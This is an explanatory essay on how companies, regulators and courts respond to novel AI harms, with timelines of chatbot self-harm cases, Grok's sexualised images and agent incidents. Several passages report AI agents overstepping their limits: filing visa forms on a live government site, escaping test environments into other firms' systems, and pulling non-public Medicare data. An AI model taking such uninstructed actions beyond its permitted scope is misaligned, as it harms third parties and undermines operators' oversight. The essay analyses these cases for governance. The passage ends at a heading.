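# How institutions respond to new kinds of AI harm

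## What is a novel AI harm, and what does responding to one involve?

A novel AI harm is one that involves an AI system and that the rules, tests and case law existing at the time did not account for. Responding may fall to the company that built the system, a regulator, a court or an insurer, but more often it falls to several of these at once, each unsure how far its own powers reach. They tend to respond late, and some of the reasons are easier to see in a small case than in a disaster.

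In 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was testing an AI agent (an AI system that takes actions, such as using websites, with limited supervision) on a practice copy of a US government form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that when the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in all. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) cites a State Department official who said that the department processed none of the applications and that its systems were not hacked or compromised; the model had used a form open to the public.

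Anyone responding to such a case has to ask whether it is a harm at all. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) rated the real-world impact of such cases as minimal, and as much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents the company had disclosed earlier in the year. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, spoke of "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". The two seem to agree about what happened, but they disagree about how much it matters that a machine did something on a government website that nobody had told it to do. Fraud ordinarily requires a person who intends to deceive, and it is hard to identify one here.

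Institutions also have to work out who is responsible for responding. Anthropic ran the test, the State Department owned the website, and the task force claimed an interest on behalf of the whole government. This is an easy case because one company was both developer and user. When a customer deploys an agent that one firm trained and another adapted, more parties could be responsible. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a meeting that the US standards agency convened of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. It lists the division of responsibility among developers, deployers and users as work still to do.

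It was also unclear what rule applied. State laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, mostly cover far more serious events. The task force declared that notifying the government and repairing the damage were "not optional" for any AI company, but as Curi and colleagues point out, it did not say what would happen to a company that failed to do either.

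### Incidents, near misses and hazards

Whether the visa forms count as an AI incident depends on the definition used. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm: injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. The harm must already have happened. The European Union's AI Act defines the "serious incidents" that companies must report in broadly the same way.

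The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, uses a broader definition than the OECD. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the OECD's definition with the database's current one, "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment". Unlike the OECD's, this definition covers events that caused no harm ("near harm") and events that nobody has yet proved ("alleged"). AIAAIC, another public repository, also accepts events that only potentially cause harm.

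A near miss is an event that caused no harm but could foreseeably have done so. A hazard is the danger itself, which may exist for years before any event. The OECD tracks hazards alongside incidents in its public monitor, and *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes them as "potential dangers". In the visa case, the hazard was a test set-up from which an agent could reach the live web. The 20 forms were arguably a near miss. If a consular officer had acted on one of them and a real applicant had been harmed, that would have been an incident in the OECD's sense.

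On that reading, the OECD's definition excludes the event, while the AI Incident Database could include it. A third approach leaves harm out of the definition. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidelines from the US standards agency (NIST), the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA), introduces the "control incident", in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or the operator's ability to oversee it. An agent hijacked by text that an attacker planted doesn't qualify, because it is following the attacker's instructions. The guidelines also distinguish control incidents, where the AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, where a computer system or its information is the target.

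Hoefer thinks the visa forms look a lot like a control incident. That seems right, though "significant" is open to interpretation and the agencies have put off deciding how to score severity. The same event can therefore count as a near miss for harm but a full incident for control. The agencies define a control near miss separately, as an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

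There is a decent case for the narrow definitions, because harm that has occurred is easier to verify and every extra category of event means more forms for companies to fill in and more for officials to read. The case for the wide ones is that they include close calls, which are more common than accidents and often have the same causes. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries routinely record near misses to detect trouble, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. They also ask whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, which neither side has answered. The visa forms could count as one incident (the same flaw throughout), two (it happened in two separate months) or 20.

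### Three meanings of "no precedent"

A precedent is a usable record of earlier cases, and people who say that an AI harm has none may mean quite different things.

By a novel harm, a lawyer usually means one that no settled rule covers and that resembles no case a court has decided. For example, when an AI agent submitted false visa forms on its own initiative, it was unclear who should answer for them or whether anyone had to tell the government. The White House announced a duty to report only after Anthropic had come forward.

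When an insurer or a safety regulator calls a harm novel, they are more likely to mean that there is no record of past accidents and losses. Pricing a risk requires a rate, which depends on both a count of the harm and a measure of exposure, meaning how many people or uses gave the harm a chance to occur. Mengesha and colleagues found that for most AI harms, the exposure figures do not exist or are not public. In one test case, they tried to count the conversations per year in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Three of the twelve were composites based on sources such as a public statement by OpenAI rather than reports of single events, which is apparently why the twelve entries represented anywhere from 10,014 to 110,025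 cases, a range too wide to be of much use to an actuary.

Engineers may instead have in mind the lack of an accepted test, like the crash test for cars. In *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), Anthropic concedes that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations that somebody built. Good evaluations are hard to build, and researchers have repeatedly found AI evaluations easy to game. The tendency that matters in the visa case is how an agent behaves when the tool it was told to use breaks. A test of this would need a broken tool, a tempting alternative within reach, and an agreed view of the right response (stop, ask, or look for another way). No such test seems to have the standing of a crash test. The model in the visa case also overstepped during an evaluation, so the testing itself created the danger.

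The three gaps need not occur together. Existing law may clearly cover a harm even though nobody knows how often it happens, and courts may still be deciding who is liable for a harm that is well documented. Filling one gap does not fill the others, and different institutions fill them.

### New harms, and old harms by new means

Much of what is called novel AI harm is familiar harm inflicted in a new way or on far more people. In voice-cloning fraud, for example, a caller uses an AI system to imitate a daughter's voice and persuades her father to send money. Fraud is an old crime, the father's loss is an ordinary financial loss, and the culprit is a person who acted deliberately. The question of the caller's guilt therefore poses little difficulty for a court.

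A voice is now weaker proof of identity than it was. Safeguards that relied on it, from a bank's telephone check to a parent recognizing a child, have lost some of their value in a way their designers did not anticipate. It is also less clear what the company that supplied the cloning tool owes the father. So the harm is old, but the failure of voice as a test of identity and the company's duties may be new.

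The total harm in a year can be treated as exposure multiplied by harm per exposure. If voice-clone fraud triples, three times as many people may be receiving such calls, or each call may be three times as likely to succeed. Only in the second case has the technique itself become more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues build their method on this distinction, and suggest estimating exposure to this fraud by combining census data on age with surveys of how often people encounter scams. This is a workable stopgap when there is no record of losses. Scale can still matter in its own right. A flaw that leads an AI agent to submit twenty stray visa applications is a nuisance, but the same flaw in an agent with millions of users could overwhelm a consulate.

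Distress from long use of a companion chatbot is a harder case. The injury is again familiar. Mengesha and colleagues describe news reports from 2024 to 2026 of people, often teenagers, who killed themselves after confiding in chatbots, in many cases over thousands of messages. They also describe wrongful-death lawsuits which allege that the chatbots lacked adequate safeguards. This could be called an old harm by new means, but it is unclear which older case is the closest analogy. The chatbot might be compared to a negligent counsellor, who has professional duties; a bad friend, who has hardly any; a defective product, which usually fails in a way that an engineer can identify; or a book, which cannot reply to its reader.

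The choice matters most where the complaint is that the chatbot failed to discourage someone. Whether a person is at fault for failing to help generally depends on the relationship, and nobody has settled what relationship a chatbot has with its user. The harm may also be a slow change over months, with no single moment at which it occurred. The OECD's "series of events" can cover such a change, but AIAAIC's definition, which uses the word "sudden", fits it badly.

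The distinction between new and old harms fits the voice-clone case fairly well and the chatbot case poorly. It is probably more useful to ask which parts of a harm are new than whether the whole harm is. The injury is old in both cases. With the cloned voice, most of the existing law still applies, but a safeguard fails. With the chatbot, any doctor would recognise the injury, but the case is novel for a judge because both how the harm comes about and what duties the company has are in dispute.

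### The stages of a response

Whatever the harm, someone has to detect, report and investigate it, assign responsibility, correct the fault and turn the lesson into a rule. In American aviation, airlines monitor flight data for problems, NASA collects confidential reports of close calls, and the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents. Courts and insurers settle who pays, manufacturers and airlines fix the aircraft, and the Federal Aviation Administration writes the lesson into binding rules. For the visa forms, Anthropic did most of these steps itself.

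Detection fails more often than one might expect of software. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Some harms with diffuse effects never appear in a company's logs and come to light only if the people affected speak up. The next step, reporting, depends on what a report is for, and there is no consensus on that. A report could give enough detail for a reader to work out the cause, or merely flag an event for someone else to investigate.

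Investigation means root-cause analysis, or working back from the incident to the technical and organisational conditions that made it possible. One framework that Sidhu and colleagues describe sorts the causes of an AI agent's failure into system factors such as training, contextual factors such as the tools it can use, and cognitive errors such as misreading a request. In the visa case, the broken practice page and the open web connection were contextual factors. The agent treated the live form as an acceptable substitute, perhaps because it misread the task or because its training rewarded finishing the job.

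Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This removes the hazard from those evaluations but does not change Claude's tendency to bypass site limits. Customers who want an agent to book flights or file paperwork cannot take the same precaution.

NIST, NSA and CISA divide incident management into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. They are writing mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, so it makes sense that they leave out assigning responsibility and making rules. Those are jobs for public bodies, and a company cannot credibly do them on its own behalf.

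Hoefer expects incident reports to inform the last stage by showing evaluators what behaviour to test for, standards bodies which precautions work, insurers which controls reduce risk, and courts which failures were foreseeable. This assumes that the investigation comes before the rule. With the visa forms, the rule came first. The White House declared its reporting duty on the day it heard from Anthropic, and left the process for carrying it out to be designed later.

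## Why does a lack of precedent slow the response?

The White House could announce a reporting duty within a day because an announcement requires very little preparation. To enforce the duty, someone has to decide which events count, which office receives the reports, how to tell a serious report from a trivial one, and what the company should have done to avoid the event. After a plane crash, officials can take most of these answers from earlier crashes. The usual explanation for late responses to new AI harms is the lack of earlier cases to consult.

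### The argument, premise by premise

The explanation runs roughly as follows:

1. Institutions act when an event fits a category they already use, such as "defective product" or "data breach".
2. A novel harm fits no existing category, or fits one only in part.
3. Without a category, an institution lacks four things: a duty on somebody to report, an agency with clear authority, an accepted measure of severity, and an agreed idea of what a careful developer would have done.
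4. Somebody has to create these before the response can go ahead, and that takes time.

If all this is right, institutions will respond later to a novel harm than to a familiar one of the same size.

The gaps cause delay at different points. Without a duty to report, no response starts until the company discloses the harm, a victim complains or a journalist finds out. Anthropic disclosed the visa forms voluntarily. If it hadn't, the State Department might have had no reason to connect them with an AI system. The delay from this gap can therefore range from none to indefinite.

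When an agency's authority is unclear, it has to work out whether it may act before it can respond. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recounts that in 2023 California's governor ordered state agencies to review their powers under existing law and recommend updates. If such a review finds a gap in an agency's powers, the agency has to wait for the legislature to fill it. Major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis by more than 100 experts.

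The lack of a severity measure mostly affects the order in which officials handle reports. Without a way to rank them, officials may leave a serious report waiting behind several trivial ones.

The lack of an agreed standard for what a careful developer would do matters most in court. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a party is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the loss. For a novel AI harm, P is unknown because nobody has a record of incidents, L is open to dispute because nobody has agreed how to measure the damage, and outsiders can rarely estimate B. The parties therefore have to argue about all three, and in the meantime developers have no clear standard to meet.

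These delays add up only if the steps have to happen in sequence. An agency cannot investigate an event it has not heard of, but a court can hear a negligence claim while a legislature is still debating. A lack of precedent should therefore delay the response, but we would need dates from actual cases to know by how much.

### Collingridge, Marchant and the evidence dilemma

The best-known theory of why societies control technologies too late comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that while a technology is young enough to control easily, people know too little about its harmful consequences to justify controlling it. By the time the consequences are apparent, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). This is because the technology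 has become entrenched. People, firms and other technologies have adjusted to it, so changing it means changing them too. For example, a company that has rebuilt its customer service around a chatbot can't easily go back to a call centre.

Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, find that the dilemma rests on three assumptions, about time, knowledge and power. They note that Collingridge is not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. These terms are hard to apply to AI because developers release new models so often that the technology is in some ways always early, while the businesses built on it may already be entrenched.

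Decent evidence supports the claim about knowledge. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models, so a developer that looked only at benchmarks would have had no warning of the problem.

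*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) fairly objects that Collingridge identifies a timing problem without explaining its cause. Its explanation is that the necessary knowledge is scattered among many people, none of whom has enough of it to act. With a companion chatbot, for example, the company has the logs, the family notices changes in the user's behaviour, and a doctor sees the symptoms. If that is right, waiting will not give anyone enough knowledge to act unless somebody collects it.

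Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, argues that technologies are developing ever faster while legal oversight is, if anything, slowing down, a mismatch known as the "pacing problem." In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), he blames gridlocked legislatures, rigid regulation and slow courts. As a result, obsolete rules govern some problems and nobody oversees others. In his introduction to Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's book on the pacing problem (2011), Andrew Askland similarly argues that rules for information technology often address a version of the technology that is already out of date.

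Writers often mention the two theories together. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), for example, applies both to generative AI, many of whose risks became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely. But the theories imply different remedies. A faster legislature would ease the pacing problem but do little about Collingridge's dilemma, because legislators would still not know what to put in the law.

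The version of Collingridge's dilemma that AI policymakers now use most is the "evidence dilemma". Bengio and colleagues describe it as a choice between acting on limited evidence, which may produce ineffective or even harmful policies, and waiting for better evidence, which may leave society vulnerable. The 2025 edition of their report, as quoted by Bommasani and colleagues, warned that early measures might turn out to be "ineffective or unnecessary", while the 2026 edition warns of "entrenching" ineffective ones. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues on California's law for frontier developers, also warns of entrenchment. The newer wording implies that a rule can become as hard to remove as a technology, so Collingridge's dilemma applies to the regulator's work as well as the engineer's.

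### How much of the harm is without a category?

The second premise is too strong. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), an essay on the global governance of AI, contrasts AI with space travel and the early internet, which opened up unfamiliar territory, whereas AI mostly transforms activities that already fall within some jurisdiction. For example, a bank that uses AI to approve loans is still regulated as a bank.

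General law also covers many new AI harms. Bengio and colleagues note that tort, criminal and contract law already apply to AI companies. Under negligence law, liability depends on whether somebody took reasonable care, even if the legislature never thought of the machine involved. Consumer protection law typically forbids misleading customers, whether by brochure or by chatbot. Computer misuse law forbids unauthorised access to other people's systems, whatever tool the intruder uses.

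But general law does not cover every case. Computer misuse offences usually require a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally, so they may not apply when an agent enters a system on its own. Negligence requires proof of causation, and Bengio and colleagues point out that AI harms are difficult to trace to particular design choices. Companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk, and several firms may share responsibility. General law also works mostly after the injury, when somebody complains. It may give the victim a claim, but it seldom requires the company to tell a regulator what happened.

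A court also doesn't need an agreed industry standard before it can say what a careful company would have done. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court found tug owners at fault for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to pick up weather warnings, although the industry had no settled practice of carrying them. Courts can easily reason this way when the precaution is cheap and obvious, as disconnecting a test of an AI agent from the live web may be. It is much less clear what a careful company would have its chatbot do over thousands of messages with a distressed teenager.

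*Social Control of Technological Risks*, by the UCLA environmental law professor Edward Parson, reviews several decades of environmental and safety regulation and concludes that a new mechanism of harm predicts difficulty and delay better than a new technology does. This is probably more accurate than saying that any lack of precedent slows the response. A new kind of engine still burns fuel and emits familiar pollutants, which regulators know how to handle. The slow, bitter cases mostly began when scientists found that something apparently harmless did damage in a way nobody had recognised, as with smog from car exhaust in the 1950s or the effect of chlorofluorocarbons on the ozone layer in the 1970s. Scientists at first disagree in good faith about such a finding, and companies with something to lose join the dispute.

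On this view, institutions should cope better with voice-clone fraud than with harm from companion chatbots. On Parson's account, many of AI's risks also depend on how people choose to use it, which is hard to foresee. He also lists AI among the technologies defined so loosely that one name covers very different activities, so a rule can easily target the wrong ones.

The first premise has exceptions too. In the early 1970s biologists began to recombine DNA from different organisms, and experts disagreed about whether this risked a catastrophe. They had no record of accidents and no reliable way to estimate the danger, yet scientists paused the research, assessed it, and resumed under tighter laboratory rules. The US government later suspended funding for experiments meant to make lethal influenza viruses transmissible among mammals. Parson attributes the early response to strong means of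 control, because public agencies paid for much of the work and the researchers formed a small, close-knit community.

A lack of precedent does not delay a response when someone already has a power they can use without it. A funder can withhold a grant on suspicion, but a regulator usually has to justify an order. Frontier AI companies pay for most of their own research, so governments have fewer opportunities to act by withholding grants.

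### Delays that precedent would not cure

The response to a harm can be slow even when there are many earlier cases to draw on, as it was for climate change. Parson notes that scientists have known the basic mechanism for more than a century, and had confirmed its potential importance two to three decades before it reached the policy agenda. He attributes most of the later "controversy" to interests that opposed controls. Even with ordinary car pollution, he writes, societies put millions of dirty cars on the road before they started cleaning them up.

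Secrecy can have the same effect. Bommasani and colleagues describe how the tobacco industry suppressed independent research and how energy companies documented the risks of climate change internally. In both cases, the public lacked access to knowledge that companies already had. Bommasani and colleagues explicitly decline to assume that AI companies share those motives, and point out that many have published safety frameworks. Still, the gap in access exists. Bengio and colleagues argue that even if researchers solved the scientific problems, developers would know things that outsiders do not, including the safety problems that arose during development and the results of internal tests. Companies have legitimate reasons for some of this secrecy, such as protecting trade secrets or keeping a model secure.

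Competition also slows the response. A firm that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival, while any harm the model causes often falls on someone else. Bengio and colleagues give the example of sexual images made without consent, which harm the victim but may not harm the company that built the tool. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) suggests that competitive pressure might even lead developers to release a system after discovering a risk. That claim is inferred from how companies in other industries have behaved, and showing that it had happened in a particular AI case would require internal documents.

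Small budgets slow a response to familiar and unfamiliar harms alike. Adam Thierer, a critic of heavy technology regulation, argues in *Governing Emerging Technology* (2022) that the speed and complexity of innovation make traditional regulation difficult. He also warns that regulators who try to cover everything stretch their staff and money until new problems overwhelm them. Precedent would help somewhat, because copying an old procedure costs less than inventing one, but agencies would still need money for more investigators. Precedent also might not end disputes over authority, since two agencies may understand a problem well and still both want to handle it or both want to avoid it.

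Novelty and incentives also reinforce each other. Parson describes an argument by the ecologists Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters about why people overexploit fisheries despite laws meant to prevent it. The size of the sustainable catch is uncertain, and political pressure pushes officials to resolve that uncertainty in favour of a larger catch. Lack of precedent could have a similar effect on an AI company. If nobody can show how often a chatbot harms its users, the company can sincerely doubt that it does, and that doubt serves its interest in leaving the product as it is.

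### The case for waiting

Delay is sometimes reasonable, because an early rule may target the wrong thing. Several governance schemes decide which models need stricter treatment by how much computing power went into training them. This was the best proxy legislators had when they wrote the thresholds, but Bengio and colleagues point out that developers have since found ways to improve models by using more computing power when the model answers, which may make such thresholds less effective.

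A premature standard can also give false reassurance, because officials who already have a number may be less inclined to look for a better one. Genus and Stirling recall that in the 1930s the findings of one leading authority came to determine the threshold for safe lead exposure, and the threshold was wrong.

Fearing the wrong risk can also cause harm. Collingridge thought nuclear power was the strongest example of his dilemma, but Parson counts it among the risks that societies have managed well. He cites a projection of about 4,000 premature cancer deaths from the Chernobyl disaster, and an estimate of 13,200 deaths from coal-fired power in the United States in 2010 alone. A country that gave up nuclear plants for fear of accidents and burned coal instead may have chosen the deadlier option. Regulators should therefore have compared the new risk with the one it would replace. This doesn't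 mean they should have waited to act, since strict controls are part of the reason for nuclear power's good record. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a similar comparison for AI, asking what risk a model adds beyond that of existing technologies such as search engines.

Thierer worries most about the "near-permanence of regulation". Companies pay to comply and officials build careers around enforcing the rules, so a mistaken law may stay in force after the reason for it has gone. He would rely on "soft law" (guidelines, codes of conduct and other expectations that the state does not directly enforce), though he calls it a second-best option. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, Marchant also defends soft law for AI but concedes that it is far from perfect.

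Soft law, such as voluntary guidelines, seems to work well when companies simply don't know how to prevent a harm. The group that drafts a guideline can revise it in weeks, and companies that lack only knowledge have good reason to follow it. Soft law is much less effective when the problem is bad incentives, because the company with the most to gain from ignoring a guideline is free to ignore it.

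Waiting also carries risks. Bommasani and colleagues use the early internet to show how initial technical choices can persist long after their risks emerge. They also argue that evidence can include more than observed harm, since people can predict what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode. Models, simulations and comparisons with other industries can justify some precautions before anyone is harmed, although they rarely settle how strict those precautions should be.

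### Rules that are cheap to get wrong

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think his dilemma was hopeless. On Genus and Stirling's account, he advised people to prefer decisions they can correct quickly and cheaply. He called the expense of correcting a mistake its "control cost", and recommended keeping several options open and avoiding large fixed investments when that cost is unknown.

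The same advice can apply to laws. The expected cost of a mistaken rule is roughly the chance that it is mistaken, multiplied by its annual cost and the number of years it stays in force. As an invented example, suppose a rule has an even chance of being wrong. If it keeps useful products off the market at a cost of $100 million a year and lasts 20 years, the expected cost of error is $1 billion. If it only requires companies to report incidents, costs them $2 million a year and expires after five years, the expected cost is $5 million. The two usual replies to the case for waiting therefore work well together, because rules that gather information reduce the annual cost and expiry clauses limit the number of years.

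Bommasani and colleagues favour measures of this kind, such as public disclosure, access for outside researchers, and systems for reporting adverse events. SB 53, the California law that Singer and colleagues examine, lets frontier developers design their own risk management but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies a role in checking the developers' claims. Scientists also want this data, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks policymakers to establish "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for frontier developers.

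The obvious weakness of a reporting law is that a report does not prevent harm by itself. If the harm is severe and irreversible, waiting for reports may do far more damage than a mistaken ban would. A reporting law also has to state what companies must report, so it may not cover a harm that its drafters did not foresee, and the first premise of the original argument then applies to reporting laws too.

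Laws that gather evidence can become entrenched like any others. Singer and colleagues expect California's first decisions, about which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports, to shape its practice for years. An expiry clause helps only if legislators seriously review the law before renewing it. The US Congress put an end date on 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. A useful rule can also lapse because nobody finds time to renew it.

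Parson would go beyond reporting. He argues that where the stakes are high and knowledge is poor, governments may have to impose controls before they know exactly which ones they need, then tighten or loosen them as evidence comes in. That means giving more power to technical bodies that can act without new legislation, which he admits raises hard questions about accountability and democratic legitimacy. Liebert and Schmidt worry instead that Collingridge's criteria, applied strictly, might stop people from developing new technologies at all. For AI, the case for inexpensive rules that are easy to correct seems strong where the aim is to learn. It is weaker for outright bans, which may cost a lot each year even if they are easy to lift.

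### What comes from novelty, and what from incentives

Two causes of delay come mainly from novelty, the lack of ways to measure severity and uncertainty about what a careful developer would do. They would slow the response even if every company were candid and every regulator well funded, because someone would still have to collect the cases and build the tests. Secrecy, competitive pressure, lobbying and small budgets would still cause delays after that work was complete.

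A lack of precedent only partly explains why there is no duty to report and no clear authority. It would be unfair to blame a legislature for not requiring reports of an event that no one had imagined. But once the event has happened and officials understand it, that excuse weakens every month. If there is still no duty two years later, the reason probably has to do with who would bear the burden of one.

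A lack of precedent should slow institutions' first response to a kind of harm more than their later ones. If they handle later cases much faster, the lack of precedent was probably a large part of the problem. Incentives or resources are the more likely cause if institutions are still just as slow once the harm and its mechanism are well understood.

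## How quickly have institutions responded to new kinds of AI harm?

Checking whether institutions respond faster to later cases requires dates that mean the same thing in every case. Six are useful: when the event happened, when the developer noticed it, when the people affected learned of it, when the public learned of it, when an authority first acted, and when a rule written for that kind of harm followed. News reports often mention a single "delay", which could be the gap between any two of these dates. Hoefer counts at least three separate delays in one small incident from 2026.

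A formal inquiry by a body with legal powers counts as official action even if it produces no result, but a letter from a single legislator doesn't, because the company is free to ignore it.

### Chatbots and self-harm

In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man in his thirties had died by suicide after confiding for about six weeks in a chatbot on an app called Chai, largely about climate change. His widow believed he would still be alive without the chatbot. This was probably the first such death to get wide attention.

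In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the developer of Replika, a companion chatbot, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of the risks to children and emotionally fragile people. The authority acted under general data protection law, without waiting for a reported death.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024 after months of talking with chatbots on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His death did more than any other to prompt legislation. His mother sued the company on 22 October, 237 days later, and most people learned of the case from the lawsuit. Character.AI announced new safety measures at about the same time. On 12 December, 51 days after the suit, the attorney general of Texas opened an investigation into Character.AI and several other companies.

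At the end of January 2025, a California state senator introduced the bill that became SB 243. The governor signed it on 13 October 2025, 356 days after the lawsuit was filed, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, about 22 months after Setzer's death. The law requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind children to take breaks. A similar law in New York took effect slightly earlier, in November 2025.

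This is fast for legislation, but the statistics will take longer. Operators must submit their first annual reports on the subject to California in July 2027, more than three years after Setzer died.

It is harder to say when the developer noticed. The company held the conversations all along, but the death happened away from the app, and a company that sees only that an account has become inactive may first learn of the death from a lawyer. The public may also learn of deaths out of order. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado who had also used Character.AI, died in November 2023, before Setzer. Her parents sued about 22 months later, in September 2025, after California's legislature had passed SB 243.

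### Sexualised images made with Grok

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into his social network, X. In late December 2025, many users began asking it to alter photographs of women, and sometimes of children, to show them in bikinis or less clothing. Grok posted the images in replies that anyone on X could see. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days.

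One much-reported image, of two young girls, dates from 28 December 2025. The first official steps came five days later, on 2 January 2026, when French ministers reported the images to prosecutors and India's technology ministry gave X 72 hours to respond to an order. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted the company on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so on 11 January. California's attorney general announced an investigation on 14 January, and the European Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January.

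X changed Grok in stages. On 9 January it restricted image generation in replies to paying subscribers, which did little to satisfy critics. On 14 January it said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes.

Britain also brought in a specific rule quickly. Creating a sexual image of an adult without consent became an offence there on 6 February, 40 days after the image of the girls. But Parliament had already passed the offence in June 2025, so the government only had to bring it into force.

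The five-day figure also depends on the starting date. In May 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that Grok would edit women's photographs in public replies to remove their clothes. Regulators acted quickly once the number of images surged, but their first orders came in January, about eight months after that report. The public took roughly as long to hear of Setzer's death.

### AI agents that left their test environments

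In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July and published a full technical report on 26 August. METR, an independent evaluator, also investigated.

The public therefore learned of the break-in within three weeks at most, but OpenAI had seen a warning sign much earlier. In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) cites OpenAI's admission that one of its teams had observed unauthorised communication between the models in late May. Nobody escalated it. Evidently, a developer can have evidence of an incident in its logs, and staff who have read it, without detecting the incident in a way that lets it respond.

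OpenAI's disclosure prompted other companies to look for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and by the next day had found three cases in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the access.

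Google's case came from the same source. Irregular, an outside firm that ran tests for several developers, had unintentionally left an internet connection open, and in May Google's Gemini model used it to get into three companies' systems. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, quotes Irregular as saying it told all the relevant developers in late July. Google confirmed the incidents publicly on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* found out about them. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google had felt the incidents did not require public disclosure. Google did contact the three companies, but the date is unclear.

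#### The Medicare statistics portal

The Australian case is the best documented, because a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from them. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing what the company described as billions of past runs.

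OpenAI reported the flaw in the Medicare portal to the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to an address where the public can report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, checked that inbox once a day and opened the message about 35 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials heard about it nine days after the email. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a summary of the Australian press coverage, adds that Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September, although OpenAI had offered a briefing in its original email.

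Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach at the United Nations in New York on 23 September (24 September in Australia), 97 days after it happened, and ordered a forensic investigation. The tabled messages show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

OpenAI apologised on 29 September, saying "We are sorry and working to do better in the future" and calling the breach "a new kind of cyber incident" (Xinhua, *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system*, 2026). That description is fair, since the intruder was a machine that nobody had told to break in, but it is a poor excuse for the late notice. Cybersecurity teams have long known that they should tell a system's owner promptly when someone has got into it. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, but acknowledged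 that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

#### The Philadelphia tip

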